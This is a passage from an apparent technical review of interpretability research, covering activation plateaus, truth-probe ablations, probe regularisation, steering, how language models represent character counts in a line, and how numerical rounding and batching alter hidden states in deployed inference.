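A plateau could mean that the model ignores a difference, or that it removes small differences as noise. If the model ignored a direction altogether, even large changes along it would have no effect. The jump at the edge of a plateau shows that larger changes do have an effect, which fits noise removal better.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such correction. A feature is a property, such as the text being in French, that corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. Many researchers believe that language models represent more features than their hidden states have dimensions. That many directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds small unwanted amounts along others. A model that computes with these features has to suppress those amounts while still responding to features that are present.

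Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reasoned that such a model should respond more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change split between two. They fitted the plateau-breaking angles for mixtures of two directions to

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two directions alone, φ sets the mixture, and α is the angle at which the mixture breaks the plateau. An exponent p of 2 means that the model gives the two directions no special treatment. With a higher p, mixtures need a larger rotation. For example, suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°. An even mixture then also breaks it at 30° if p is 2, at about 31.5° if p is 2.3, and at 45° in the limit of very large p.

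They got likely feature directions by subtracting the average hidden states of matched prompts, for example those of "She ran home" from those of "He ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for 318 pairs of these directions, compared with about 2.0 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts. When they gradually rotated the likely feature directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. For likely feature directions, p was also above 2 in five other models.

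The effect is consistent but small, as the 1.5° in the example shows. It may be larger for the model's true features, which the prompt differences only approximate. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the features and between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned directions. But that network is very different from a language model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact values. Early experiments also suggested to them that searching for high p finds directions that don't otherwise behave like features.

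Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, provide more evidence for correction in general. They moved hidden states towards random points and recorded how far each had to go before the final layer changed by a set amount. The plateaus were flatter around states from real text than around random points with the same average and covariance, or around artificial combinations of features. If the later layers were simply insensitive, the plateaus should have been equally flat around all of these starting points.

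It is still unclear how the correction works. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the later layers might move any unusual state back towards the region where ordinary states lie, without treating particular features specially. Alternatively, plateaus might reflect a general robustness that the model acquires in training.

The size of the plateau matters more for resolution than the mechanism does. If the states of two real prompts lie on the same plateau, the model's next prediction is nearly the same for both, even when a probe can tell them apart. But the experiments use blends and rotations that may not match the state of any real prompt, so they don't show how often real differences are that small. They also measure the response at only one token. Later tokens can use the altered state from the middle layers, before the correction is complete, so a difference that hardly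 affects the next word might still affect a later one.

### Removing parts of a truth probe

Some interventions directly test whether a model uses the direction that a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to be deceptive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. The probe used one direction in the layer-20 state at the last prompt token and separated true from false statements almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, where chance is 0.5.

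The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a list of 16,384. They treated these directions as features and ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the gap between the scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

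Removing a feature meant subtracting its contribution from the hidden state and running the remaining layers. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't due to a general breakdown.

The contrast between 27% and 6% depends on the number of features removed. Removing only 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

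They also compared sets of equal size with removal of the probe's whole direction:

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | Under 1% |

Removing the whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so the model evidently uses it to some extent. The features most aligned with the probe had little effect, partly because alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature that points exactly along the probe but is rarely active contributes little to any answer. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using a probe's weights to identify causes than against the probe itself.

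The choice of task may also have limited the effect. A model that lied reliably would almost never be right, but this one was right 40% of the time and answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. The truth of a statement seems to have had only a limited influence on the model's answers, so an intervention had less to disrupt. Of the 90 answers that changed in this sample, 86 went from "True" to "False", so some of the shared features may represent a general tendency to answer "True" rather than the truth of the statement.

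### Why an accurate probe can find a useless direction

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how the way an investigator fits a probe can lead it to a direction that the model doesn't use. They study regression probes, which estimate a number from the hidden state. Along each of the perpendicular directions in which the states vary independently, the probe's weight is

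w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the state's position along that direction and the target, v is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a tiny variance can produce a huge weight.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points along the first.

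Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the layer-8 state at the end of one person's name and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's state. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the second person's. They compared probes fitted with and without a penalty to a direction trained directly to make this swap work:

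| How they found the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Training on the swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The errors are mean squared errors, and the birth years are scaled to have a variance of 1. The probe without a penalty predicted the years most accurately, but swapping along its direction was no better than not swapping. The probe with a penalty roughly halved the error after the swap, and its direction was much closer to the direction learned by training on swaps.

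Testing on new data would have cast doubt on the probe without a penalty here, because its error rose to 0.38 on people outside its training set, compared with 0.28 for the other probe. But the same test did not expose the problem in a small transformer that predicts symbols from an artificial random process. On new sequences, the probe without a penalty still read the model's estimate of the process's hidden state about ten times more accurately than the other probe, even though its direction still had almost no effect on the output.

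Directions that have no effect individually might have one in combination, so Emneby and colleagues searched for an effective combination among the 100 directions with the largest weights in the Llama probe. They found none, which makes the null result more convincing, though those directions accounted for only about 35% of the probe's squared weight.

Activation plateaus may be part of the explanation. States vary very little along the useless direction, so swapping real values barely moves them, and later layers may remove such small changes as noise. A much larger push along the same direction might affect the output, but that would show only that the model can respond to the direction, not that it uses differences of the size that real inputs produce.

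The recommendation to use a penalty also has limits. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by checking which value made the interventions work best, and too strong a penalty made them work less well. Their theory covers regression probes, while most probes of language models predict categories.

### Steering towards an answer

Researchers also add a direction to the hidden state to test whether this steers the model towards a chosen answer. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) used this test as part of an audit of eight language models. The models read engineering sketches as lists of numbers and had to choose one of eight answers describing how two parts of a sketch were related, for example whether they were parallel.

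Linear probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725 on macro-F1, which weights each possible answer equally and has a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344, where chance is 0.125. Mistral-7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, so the preferences explain only part of the gap between the models and the probes.

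The comparison favours the probes, which learned from thousands of labelled examples while the models had none. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised their scores to between 0.637 and 0.699. The gap may therefore have come largely from the models' lack of training on the task, although fine-tuning can also change the hidden states.

To steer the models, Liang and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states for unrelated and parallel parts and added it at several strengths. At the highest strength, this changed at most 7.0% of the answers to "Parallel", and random directions changed about as many. The scale of hidden states varies between models, so the same strength may be a large push in one and a small push in another. Some pushes may therefore have been too small to leave a plateau.

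In another intervention, they added noise to the tokens describing one part of the sketch and then restored its original hidden states at one layer. Doing this at layer 4 recovered the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that the probe depends on those states, but not whether the models use them to answer.

Steering worked much better for Ravulapalli and Chadha. When the fully trained Pythia-1.4B and a probe disagreed about which word went with a name, they pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. Accuracy over all prompts rose from 32% to 75%. However, each push was half as long as the hidden state. The result shows that the later layers can respond to the direction, but not that the model normally uses it.

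### What an intervention without effect leaves open

Even a well-designed intervention can miss something that the model uses. Suppose a hidden state contains two copies of a value, x₁ and x₂, both 0 or both 1, and the next layer computes the larger of the two. Setting only one copy to zero never changes the result, so an investigator who removed them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. Setting both to zero changes the result whenever the value is 1, which shows that the model uses it.

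A model can also use a value differently in different contexts. If a later layer multiplies x by 1 in half of all contexts and by −1 in the other half, increasing x has no effect on average, even though the output always depends on x. Liang and colleagues suggest that, for their sketches, the models may similarly rely on several context-dependent features instead of one shared direction. Effects can also cancel within a set of features. Tiwari and colleagues changed 31% of the answers by removing 96 shared features but only 10% by removing all 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answers in the opposite direction.

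Moving a state outside its normal range can also hide the model's use of a difference. A unit that computes tanh(x) clearly separates inputs of 0 and 1, with outputs of 0 and 0.76. If an intervention first shifts both inputs up by 5, the outputs become 0.9999 and 1.0000, which are almost the same.

Unnatural states can also make a model appear to use a direction that it normally doesn't. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that such states can activate computations that ordinary inputs never trigger. Giglemiani and colleagues found weaker plateaus around artificial states, which adds to this concern because a change that the model would normally correct may have an effect when the state is unusual.

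Copying values from real inputs reduces the risk of creating a state that no input would produce. Peng and Nuchged replaced part of the hidden state for one recording with the same part from another, in which the same speaker said the same words with a different emotion. They chose directions that carried information about the emotion but did not directly set the option scores. The replacement usually had little effect on the answer. However, copied values can still conflict with the rest of the state. In the example with two copies, replacing only x₁ can leave one copy at 0 and the other at 1, which no input would produce.

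Peng and Nuchged also replaced the whole hidden state at the same layer to check that a change there could affect the answer. Without such a check, a null effect might only mean that the intervention came too late, after the model had already passed the information to other layers or tokens.

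## Character counting measured by several methods

Applying several methods to a single graded quantity whose true value is known can show whether they agree. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this with the number of characters in a line of text. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, and first published the results in October 2025.

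Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model has to produce a newline whenever the next word would not fit. It receives only a sequence of tokens, which vary in length, so it cannot see when a line is nearly full, as people can. In one of the researchers' prompts, the width is 50 characters and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The word "aluminum", with its space and full stop, needs 10 more, so the model should start a new line. In a version of the sentence about tin, the next word fits. To handle both cases, the model has to combine the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word.

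For their main dataset, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku usually broke lines correctly by the third line.

### Features, probes and a curve of averages

The researchers began with a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, which gave them 10 million features. Ten features in the early layers tracked the character count, each over its own range. At the word "called", for example, one active feature covered counts from about 35 to 55 and another covered 45 to 65. These ranges are wide but overlap, so the relative strengths of two features can locate the count more precisely than either range alone.

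A linear probe of the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation would be about 43 characters, and the probe's typical error would be 43 × √0.015, or 5.3 characters. The true error is probably closer to 4, because every line passes through the low counts and only long lines reach the high ones. A set of 150 logistic probes, one for each count, had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters.

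The two kinds of probe therefore agree well. If the errors follow a bell curve, a probe with an error of 5 orders two counts correctly 75% of the time when they are about 5 characters apart, and 90% of the time when they are about 9 apart.

The noise in this measurement comes from natural variation between texts, so nobody had to choose it. Two different lines of 42 characters have different hidden states, which limits how precisely a probe can read the count. Some of this variation comes from the way Haiku counts. Attention heads in the first layer, layer 0, roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. The summed output of five of these heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93. Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97, which cuts the typical error by about a third.

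To study the geometry, the researchers averaged the layer-2 states for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a winding curve, and six directions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features trace almost the same curve. The curve's intrinsic dimension is 1 because only the count changes along it. Neither this number nor the 95% measures how finely the layer separates counts. Averaging removes the variation between texts that limits the probes.

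### Why the path bends

If a model placed the counts along a straight line from zero, with neighbours one unit apart, the state for 150 would be 150 units long. Such long vectors would be hard for the rest of the network to handle, and normalisation would remove most of the benefit, because points far out along a line have nearly the same direction. A shorter line would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart despite noise.

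Bending the line solves this problem. A circle of radius 24 has room for 150 points with neighbours one unit apart, and two more dimensions allow further bends. Suppose that θ goes once around the circle over the range of counts and that the state is

(R/√2) × (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

Every state now has length R, and neighbours are one unit apart when R is only about 10.7. A real model can't use a closed loop, because the counts 1 and 150 would be neighbours, but bending an open curve helps in the same way.

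The bends also make the similarity between distant counts rise and fall. In this example, the cosine similarity of two states separated by an angle Δ is (cos Δ + cos 3Δ)/2. It starts at 1 for identical counts, drops to −0.27 for counts 27 apart, and rises to 0.27 for counts 48 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and they found it in the average states, the probes and the features. The ringing does little harm in this example, because states 48 counts apart are still separated by about 13 units. In Haiku, the attention heads that use the count give most of their weight to the strongest match, so weaker matches have little effect.

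The researchers argue that the rippled shape is optimal. They start from an ideal pattern in which each state resembles its neighbours and is perpendicular to all the others. This pattern needs many dimensions, and its best approximation in a few dimensions has ripples. The argument explains the shape well, but only shows that it is optimal for the assumed pattern, which may not be the best one for breaking lines.

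A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Haiku represents the width on a similar curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width. If both quantities lay on straight lines, their product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line.

One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so a later layer that received only this head's output would confuse the two counts. Other heads peak at different distances from the end of the line, and the heads' combined output distinguishes counts across the whole range.

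### Longer counts are less precise

The features and probes for high counts respond to wider ranges than those for low counts, much as people find large numbers harder to tell apart than small ones. The overall error of 5 characters is therefore probably higher than the error at the start of a line and lower than the error at the end of a long one. Reporting the error separately for each range of counts would be more informative.

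Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar loss of precision in behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words. The lengths were almost always exact for targets up to 10 words, and the errors then grew slowly to a median of just under 4 words for a target of 24. The model's states for length also lay on curves with ringing, much like those in Haiku. Because the two models showed similar curves on different tasks, the curve is less likely to be specific to one network.

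### Changing the count inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the curve by removing the directions that contain it from one early layer. Haiku became much worse at predicting newlines but hardly worse at predicting other tokens, so the removal did not disrupt its predictions generally.

They also changed the count directly in the aluminium prompt. They subtracted the average state for the true count of 42 and added the average state for another count, repeating this for a range of counts. They did this in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, so that the counts at both tokens stayed consistent. Changing the state only along the six directions of the curve was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line.

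This kind of sweep could also measure the model's own resolution. The word fits only if the count is 40 or less, so a model that counted perfectly would switch from the word to the newline between 40 and 41. A more gradual switch would mean that the model uses a coarser count. One prompt is too few for a general estimate, but the method measures resolution in characters, so the result can be compared with the probe's error.

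Dunefsky and colleagues made a similar change in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained two random strings of the same length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the states at the ends of the first two strings with states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The effect varied with the substituted length, which is stronger evidence of a graded quantity than a change from one answer to another.

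The error of 5 characters applies to ordinary prose, and a few symbols can make the count much less reliable. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line, Haiku no longer predicted the newline. These characters mark positions in records of changes to computer code, and some counting heads attended to them as well as to the previous newline. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

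### Where the measures disagree

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the analysis on models whose weights are public. It used 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters, and took the layer in each model where a linear probe read the count best. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction was a newline where the text had one:

| Model | Probe R² | Variance of the average states in three directions | Newlines predicted |
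|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.491 | 98.2% | 64–75% (range for Gemma-3 models) |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) |

The measures give similar results for the strongest and weakest models, but rank the models in between differently. Gemma-2-9B has the best probe score and predicts newlines well, while GPT-2 does poorly on every measure. The probe recovers the character count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, but Pythia-410m predicts newlines far more often. Gemma-3-4B has the most compact set of averages but the second-worst probe score, which is possible because the averages can lie on a neat curve while the individual states are widely scattered around it.

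To predict newlines, a model has to recognise that the text has a fixed width and guess the next word, as well as count characters. T-Tech suggests that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more than a model's size, which fits the poor results of even the largest GPT-2.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe predicted the character count in Llama-3.1-8B best from layer 5, with an R² of 0.86 for counts from 20 to 150. If those counts are evenly spread, the probe's root-mean-square error is about 14 characters. On text wrapped at 150 characters, the model's line breaks were off by only 7.6 characters on average. The comparison is rough, because the two figures use different error measures and the second covers only line breaks, but it suggests that the model uses a more precise count than this probe can recover.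 This may be because a linear probe fits a curved representation poorly or because later layers refine the count.

Todd and colleagues found that the average states at layer 5 form a helix-like curve, with 96.8% of their variance in three directions. Removing these directions raised the line-break error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at width 150, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. Removing three directions defined by probes, one for the count and two for its position around the helix, had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters but increased the error for wider lines. Both sets of directions carry the count, but the model evidently depends much more on the first set. Emneby and colleagues similarly found, in their work on birth years, that a probe can read a quantity well along directions the model hardly uses.

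### Training Llama toward a helix

Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the line breaks by training the hidden states directly. Their target for a count v was the helix

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

with a period T of 155 characters. Using the three probes as coordinates, the training moved the average state for each count towards its point on the helix and halved the scatter around the averages. It never checked whether the model predicted newlines correctly. For comparison, they trained a second version in the usual way, on the text itself. Both versions learned from lines of up to 150 characters, and training changed only a small set of added weights in the first six layers. The researchers then tested them on widths up to 300:

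| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Fit to the helix (R²), counts 20–150 | Fit to the helix (R²), counts 20–300 | Average line-break error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.18 | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on the text | 0.73 | 0.19 | 4.6 characters |
| Trained toward the helix | 0.93 | 0.34 | 7.3 characters |

Training toward the helix nearly halved the error, which is impressive for a method that never used the correct output. But the fit to the helix poorly predicts how well the model breaks lines. Ordinary training removed two-thirds of the error while barely changing the fit, and the version with by far the best fit made larger errors than the ordinarily trained one.

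Most of the improvement also came from outside the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying the 1,024 directions that had changed most at layer 5 in the helix-trained version reduced it to 9.3.

They describe their results as a functional validation of the earlier account of counting. That description is a little strong, given the comparisons with other training targets. Training the same weights so that a linear probe would read the correct count gave an error of 7.9, so the helix accounts for only 0.6 of the 6.2-character improvement. Most of the rest could have come from teaching the model the count in any form. Placing an ideal helix in the three directions whose removal had done so much damage hardly helped, with an error of 13.2. These results are stronger evidence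 that the count matters than that a helix is the right shape for it.

The period of the helix may also depend partly on the data. T-Tech measured a period of about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, close to the 150-character width of the text it used. In Todd and colleagues' wider test, the curve did not make a second turn for counts above 150, as a true helix with a fixed period would have, so the fit fell sharply in all three versions.

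### What most properties lack

Character counting is an unusually good test case. A short program can calculate the true count at every token, so an investigator can express any error in characters. The count also visibly affects one token, the newline, and each line has a correct answer. The researchers could also change the hidden states and run the rest of the model.

Most properties of text lack the first two advantages. There is no agreed scale for how polite a letter is or how well an argument supports its conclusion, so an investigator can't say how small a difference a layer should detect. Such properties also affect many words at once, and no single token shows whether the model got them right. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric approach is difficult to apply to concepts without a simple numerical description. Whether researchers can intervene depends on the model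 rather than the property. Anthropic's researchers could change Haiku's hidden states, but outsiders generally need models with public weights, such as Llama.

Even with all three advantages, Gurnee and colleagues failed at first. They began with probes and interventions alone, and trained the probes to read a mixture of token position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly. They also didn't expect the model to store the line width only at newlines. They made progress after they used features found without labels to work out which quantities to measure and where.

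## What stored activations show about a running model

To measure resolution, researchers usually run models on text they have chosen, save the hidden states, and analyse them afterwards, as in the research on character counting. A model in use processes each request alongside other people's requests, reads text that no researcher chose, and continues from its own output. Any of these differences can change the hidden states or make an earlier measurement a poor guide to them.

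### The same prompt in a different batch

Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer rounds after each addition, and the order of the additions can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16 (bf16). Just above 1, the numbers this format can store are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

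Each layer of a language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time. A server groups requests that arrive together, and its graphics processor divides up the additions differently for small and large groups, so the hidden states for one user's prompt depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes varying results to these changes in batch size. It argues that the common explanation, that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical results to the last bit.

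Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how large this effect is. The study ran three models on short texts in batches of 4, 8 and 16, and compared the states at the last prompt token. The table gives the median distance between two runs of the same prompt, as a share of the state's length:

| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0 |
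| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | Unusable | 0.00005% |

Fp16 is another 16-bit format, and fp32 uses 32 bits. The spread in bf16 is about eight times that in fp16, which fits the three extra binary digits fp16 keeps (2³ = 8). But fp16 can't store numbers above 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceed that. Every state Khatri recorded in fp16 from Gemma's deeper layers was invalid.

*LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make inference repeatable, describes these errors as spreading across layers and generation steps. Khatri found little growth across layers, with deeper layers typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third.

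### The spread as a tolerance

A deployed model has this noise whether or not anyone measures it, so it could supply a tolerance that the investigator doesn't have to invent. One would run each prompt at many batch sizes and calculate the covariance matrix Σ of the resulting states. If the average states of two prompts differ by Δ, then

d′² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

and one could count the prompts as distinguishable when d′ exceeds 1. Khatri's data give some support for treating the spread as noise. The states from batches of 4, 8 and 16 were all about equally far apart, whereas a steady drift with batch size would have put 4 and 16 furthest apart.

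Two prompts can be easy to distinguish even when their states are closer together than those from two runs of the same prompt, so comparing these distances is not enough. Suppose a state has 4,096 components, each with independent noise of 0.02. Two runs of the same prompt would then typically be 0.02 × √2 × √4,096, or about 1.8, apart. The closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama's final layer was only 0.620 apart. Yet d′ for this pair would be 0.620/0.02 = 31, because an observer who knows the direction in which they differ can ignore the noise in every other direction.

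Real rounding noise isn't equal in all directions. Khatri found that it was generally largest in the directions in which the states vary most, with a median rank correlation of 0.88. An investigator therefore has to estimate the noise covariance matrix Σ. With 4,096 components, the estimate needs more than 4,096 samples to be invertible. Pooling deviations from many prompts would help if the noise is similar across them.

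The resulting tolerance would depend on how the model is run. In Khatri's tests of Llama in fp32, it would be zero, and every difference would count, as in the view based on exact distinctness. Software that always adds in the same order also removes the spread between batches. It runs more slowly, though the slowdown is shrinking. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version.

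When counting possible outputs, Meyer and colleagues set the tolerance to the gap between neighbouring fp16 numbers. This is probably too small for a busy server, since Khatri found that components typically differed by two to four such gaps between batches. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) studies a model that processes each position several times, and divides the change in each component by the bf16 rounding error at that component's size. It also notes that the rounding errors of two such passes are correlated, because the operations are the same. A difference smaller than the rounding error may therefore still be consistent.

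*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a threshold on measured numerical noise to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. The method collects scores from trusted runs, including runs on different hardware, and flags a provider whose scores fall outside that range. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling runs from two types of processor widened the range enough to make a small change in sampling temperature harder to detect. A tolerance for measuring resolution would also get coarser the more hardware it had to cover.

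*Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) instead trains noise into a model, so that overlap between hidden states limits what later layers can distinguish. The altered model's predictions stay close to the original's, but according to the paper, the original may not have the same probabilistic structure. None of these works measures how finely an ordinary layer separates inputs relative to that layer's own spread between batches.

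### Position 7 mistaken for position 6

Rounding can also make a later layer confuse two states that remain different. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) show this in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, using an earlier theoretical design for a transformer that simulates a computer. To fetch the symbol stored at a given position, the design represents each position i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. Attention then selects the stored vector whose inner product with the requested position's vector is largest.

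In exact arithmetic, a vector's inner product with itself is always the largest. Rounding the vectors to bf16 changes this for position 7:

| | Vector for 7 | Vector for 6 | 7 with 7 | 7 with 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, −0.1) | (0.6975, 0.1162, −0.6975, −0.1162) | 1 | 0.9997 |
| bf16 | (0.6992, 0.1001, −0.6992, −0.1001) | (0.6992, 0.1162, −0.6992, −0.1162) | 0.9979 | 1.0011 |

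The first components, 0.7 and 0.6975, round to the same number. The model then selects the vector for 6 because its second component is larger, and so retrieves the wrong symbol. An equality test or a suitable probe would still distinguish the two rounded vectors. Higher precision only delays the failure, to position 8 in fp16, 61 in fp32 and 7,875 in a 64-bit format.

This is a hand-built code, and nobody has shown that trained models use one like it. Brösamle and Eckstein's own design avoids the problem by writing positions in binary, with components that rounding doesn't change. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles step by step. A six-layer model failed on long solutions. Switching its activations from bf16 to fp32 didn't help, but adding two layers nearly eliminated the failures. Rounding evidently wasn't the main limit there, although they caution that longer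 runs might change this conclusion.

### Rounding weights, activations and stored attention states

Companies often reduce precision further to save memory, and the effect depends on which numbers they round. Rounding the weights, as Nikolaou and colleagues did in their collision tests, produces a different network, and the change is large compared with batch noise. Karvonen and colleagues compressed hidden states into short fingerprints and could tell a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly using two output tokens. A resolution measured on the original model may therefore not hold for the version that customers use.

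Rounding the activations can merge states directly, as von Strauss found with 4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding also gave some pairs of prompts nearly equal states throughout the network. At full precision, such pairs appeared only in early layers and only at the loosest tolerance, 0.01.

The damage can also appear far from the rounded layer. In *InfoQ*, Akbulut, Shalby and colleagues (2025) started with image classifiers at 8-bit precision, lowered the precision of one layer at a time, and estimated how much information later layers carried about the image and its label. When lowering a layer's precision changed these estimates more, it also tended to reduce accuracy more. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose where to measure partly by looking for a correlation above 0.7. But a layer's resolution does depend on the precision of the layers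 before it.

The third kind of rounding affects the key-value cache. For every earlier token, a language model stores numbers called keys and values, which attention uses at later positions. Storing these in 8 bits doesn't change the weights, but it gives later positions a coarser record of the earlier text. An investigator who saves hidden states from a single pass over a prompt, without a rounded cache, won't see this loss. Karvonen and colleagues treated cache rounding as a separate fault from 4-bit weights and could detect it in Llama-3.1-8B from a few thousand output tokens.

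### Different texts, positions and formats

New text can change a measurement much more than rounding does. Khatri's probes were 91% to 99% accurate at identifying spam messages but only 74% to 87% accurate on the sentiment of film reviews, even with training and test data from the same source. Khatri also trained separate probes at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. On examples where two runs had produced the same tokens, accuracy fell from 94.6% at the last prompt token to 87.7% at the 20th generated token.

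Khatri tested each of these probes at the position and on the dataset it was trained for. A deployed probe often has to work on inputs unlike its training data, and it may fail on them even though the layer still separates the classes. Suppose a probe gives readings of −1 for harmless texts and +1 for harmful ones, and raises an alarm above 0. A new prompt format adds 1.5 to every reading, giving 0.5 and 2.5. The probe now flags everything, and its accuracy on a balanced test set drops to 50%. The two classes are still 2 apart, so moving the cutoff to 1.5 restores perfect accuracy.

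One can tell the difference by training a new probe on the new inputs. If the new probe succeeds, the layer still separates them, and the old probe had the wrong cutoff or direction. If it fails, the layer may have become coarser, but the failure doesn't prove this.

Sometimes the representation itself changes, as Todd and colleagues found when they tested Llama's character counts on wider lines. Prompt format also needs a separate test, because Khatri used raw text, while chat products normally wrap each message in markers that show who is speaking. Khatri's results were stable across batches, but this is not evidence that they would be stable across formats.

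### When a rounding error changes a word

During generation, each token the model picks becomes part of its input. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a rounding error usually doesn't change the choice, so the next step starts from the same text. The error can change the choice when the top two scores are nearly tied.

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a bf16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so its answer continued with "have" instead of "know". The probabilities in the first run imply that the two words' scores were 0.125 apart, which is one bf16 step for scores between 16 and 32. A single rounding step may therefore have changed the word.

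Khatri counted how often this happened when only the batch size changed:

| Format | First generated token differs | 20th generated token differs |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 2.1% | 25% |
| fp16 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| fp32 | 0% | 0% |

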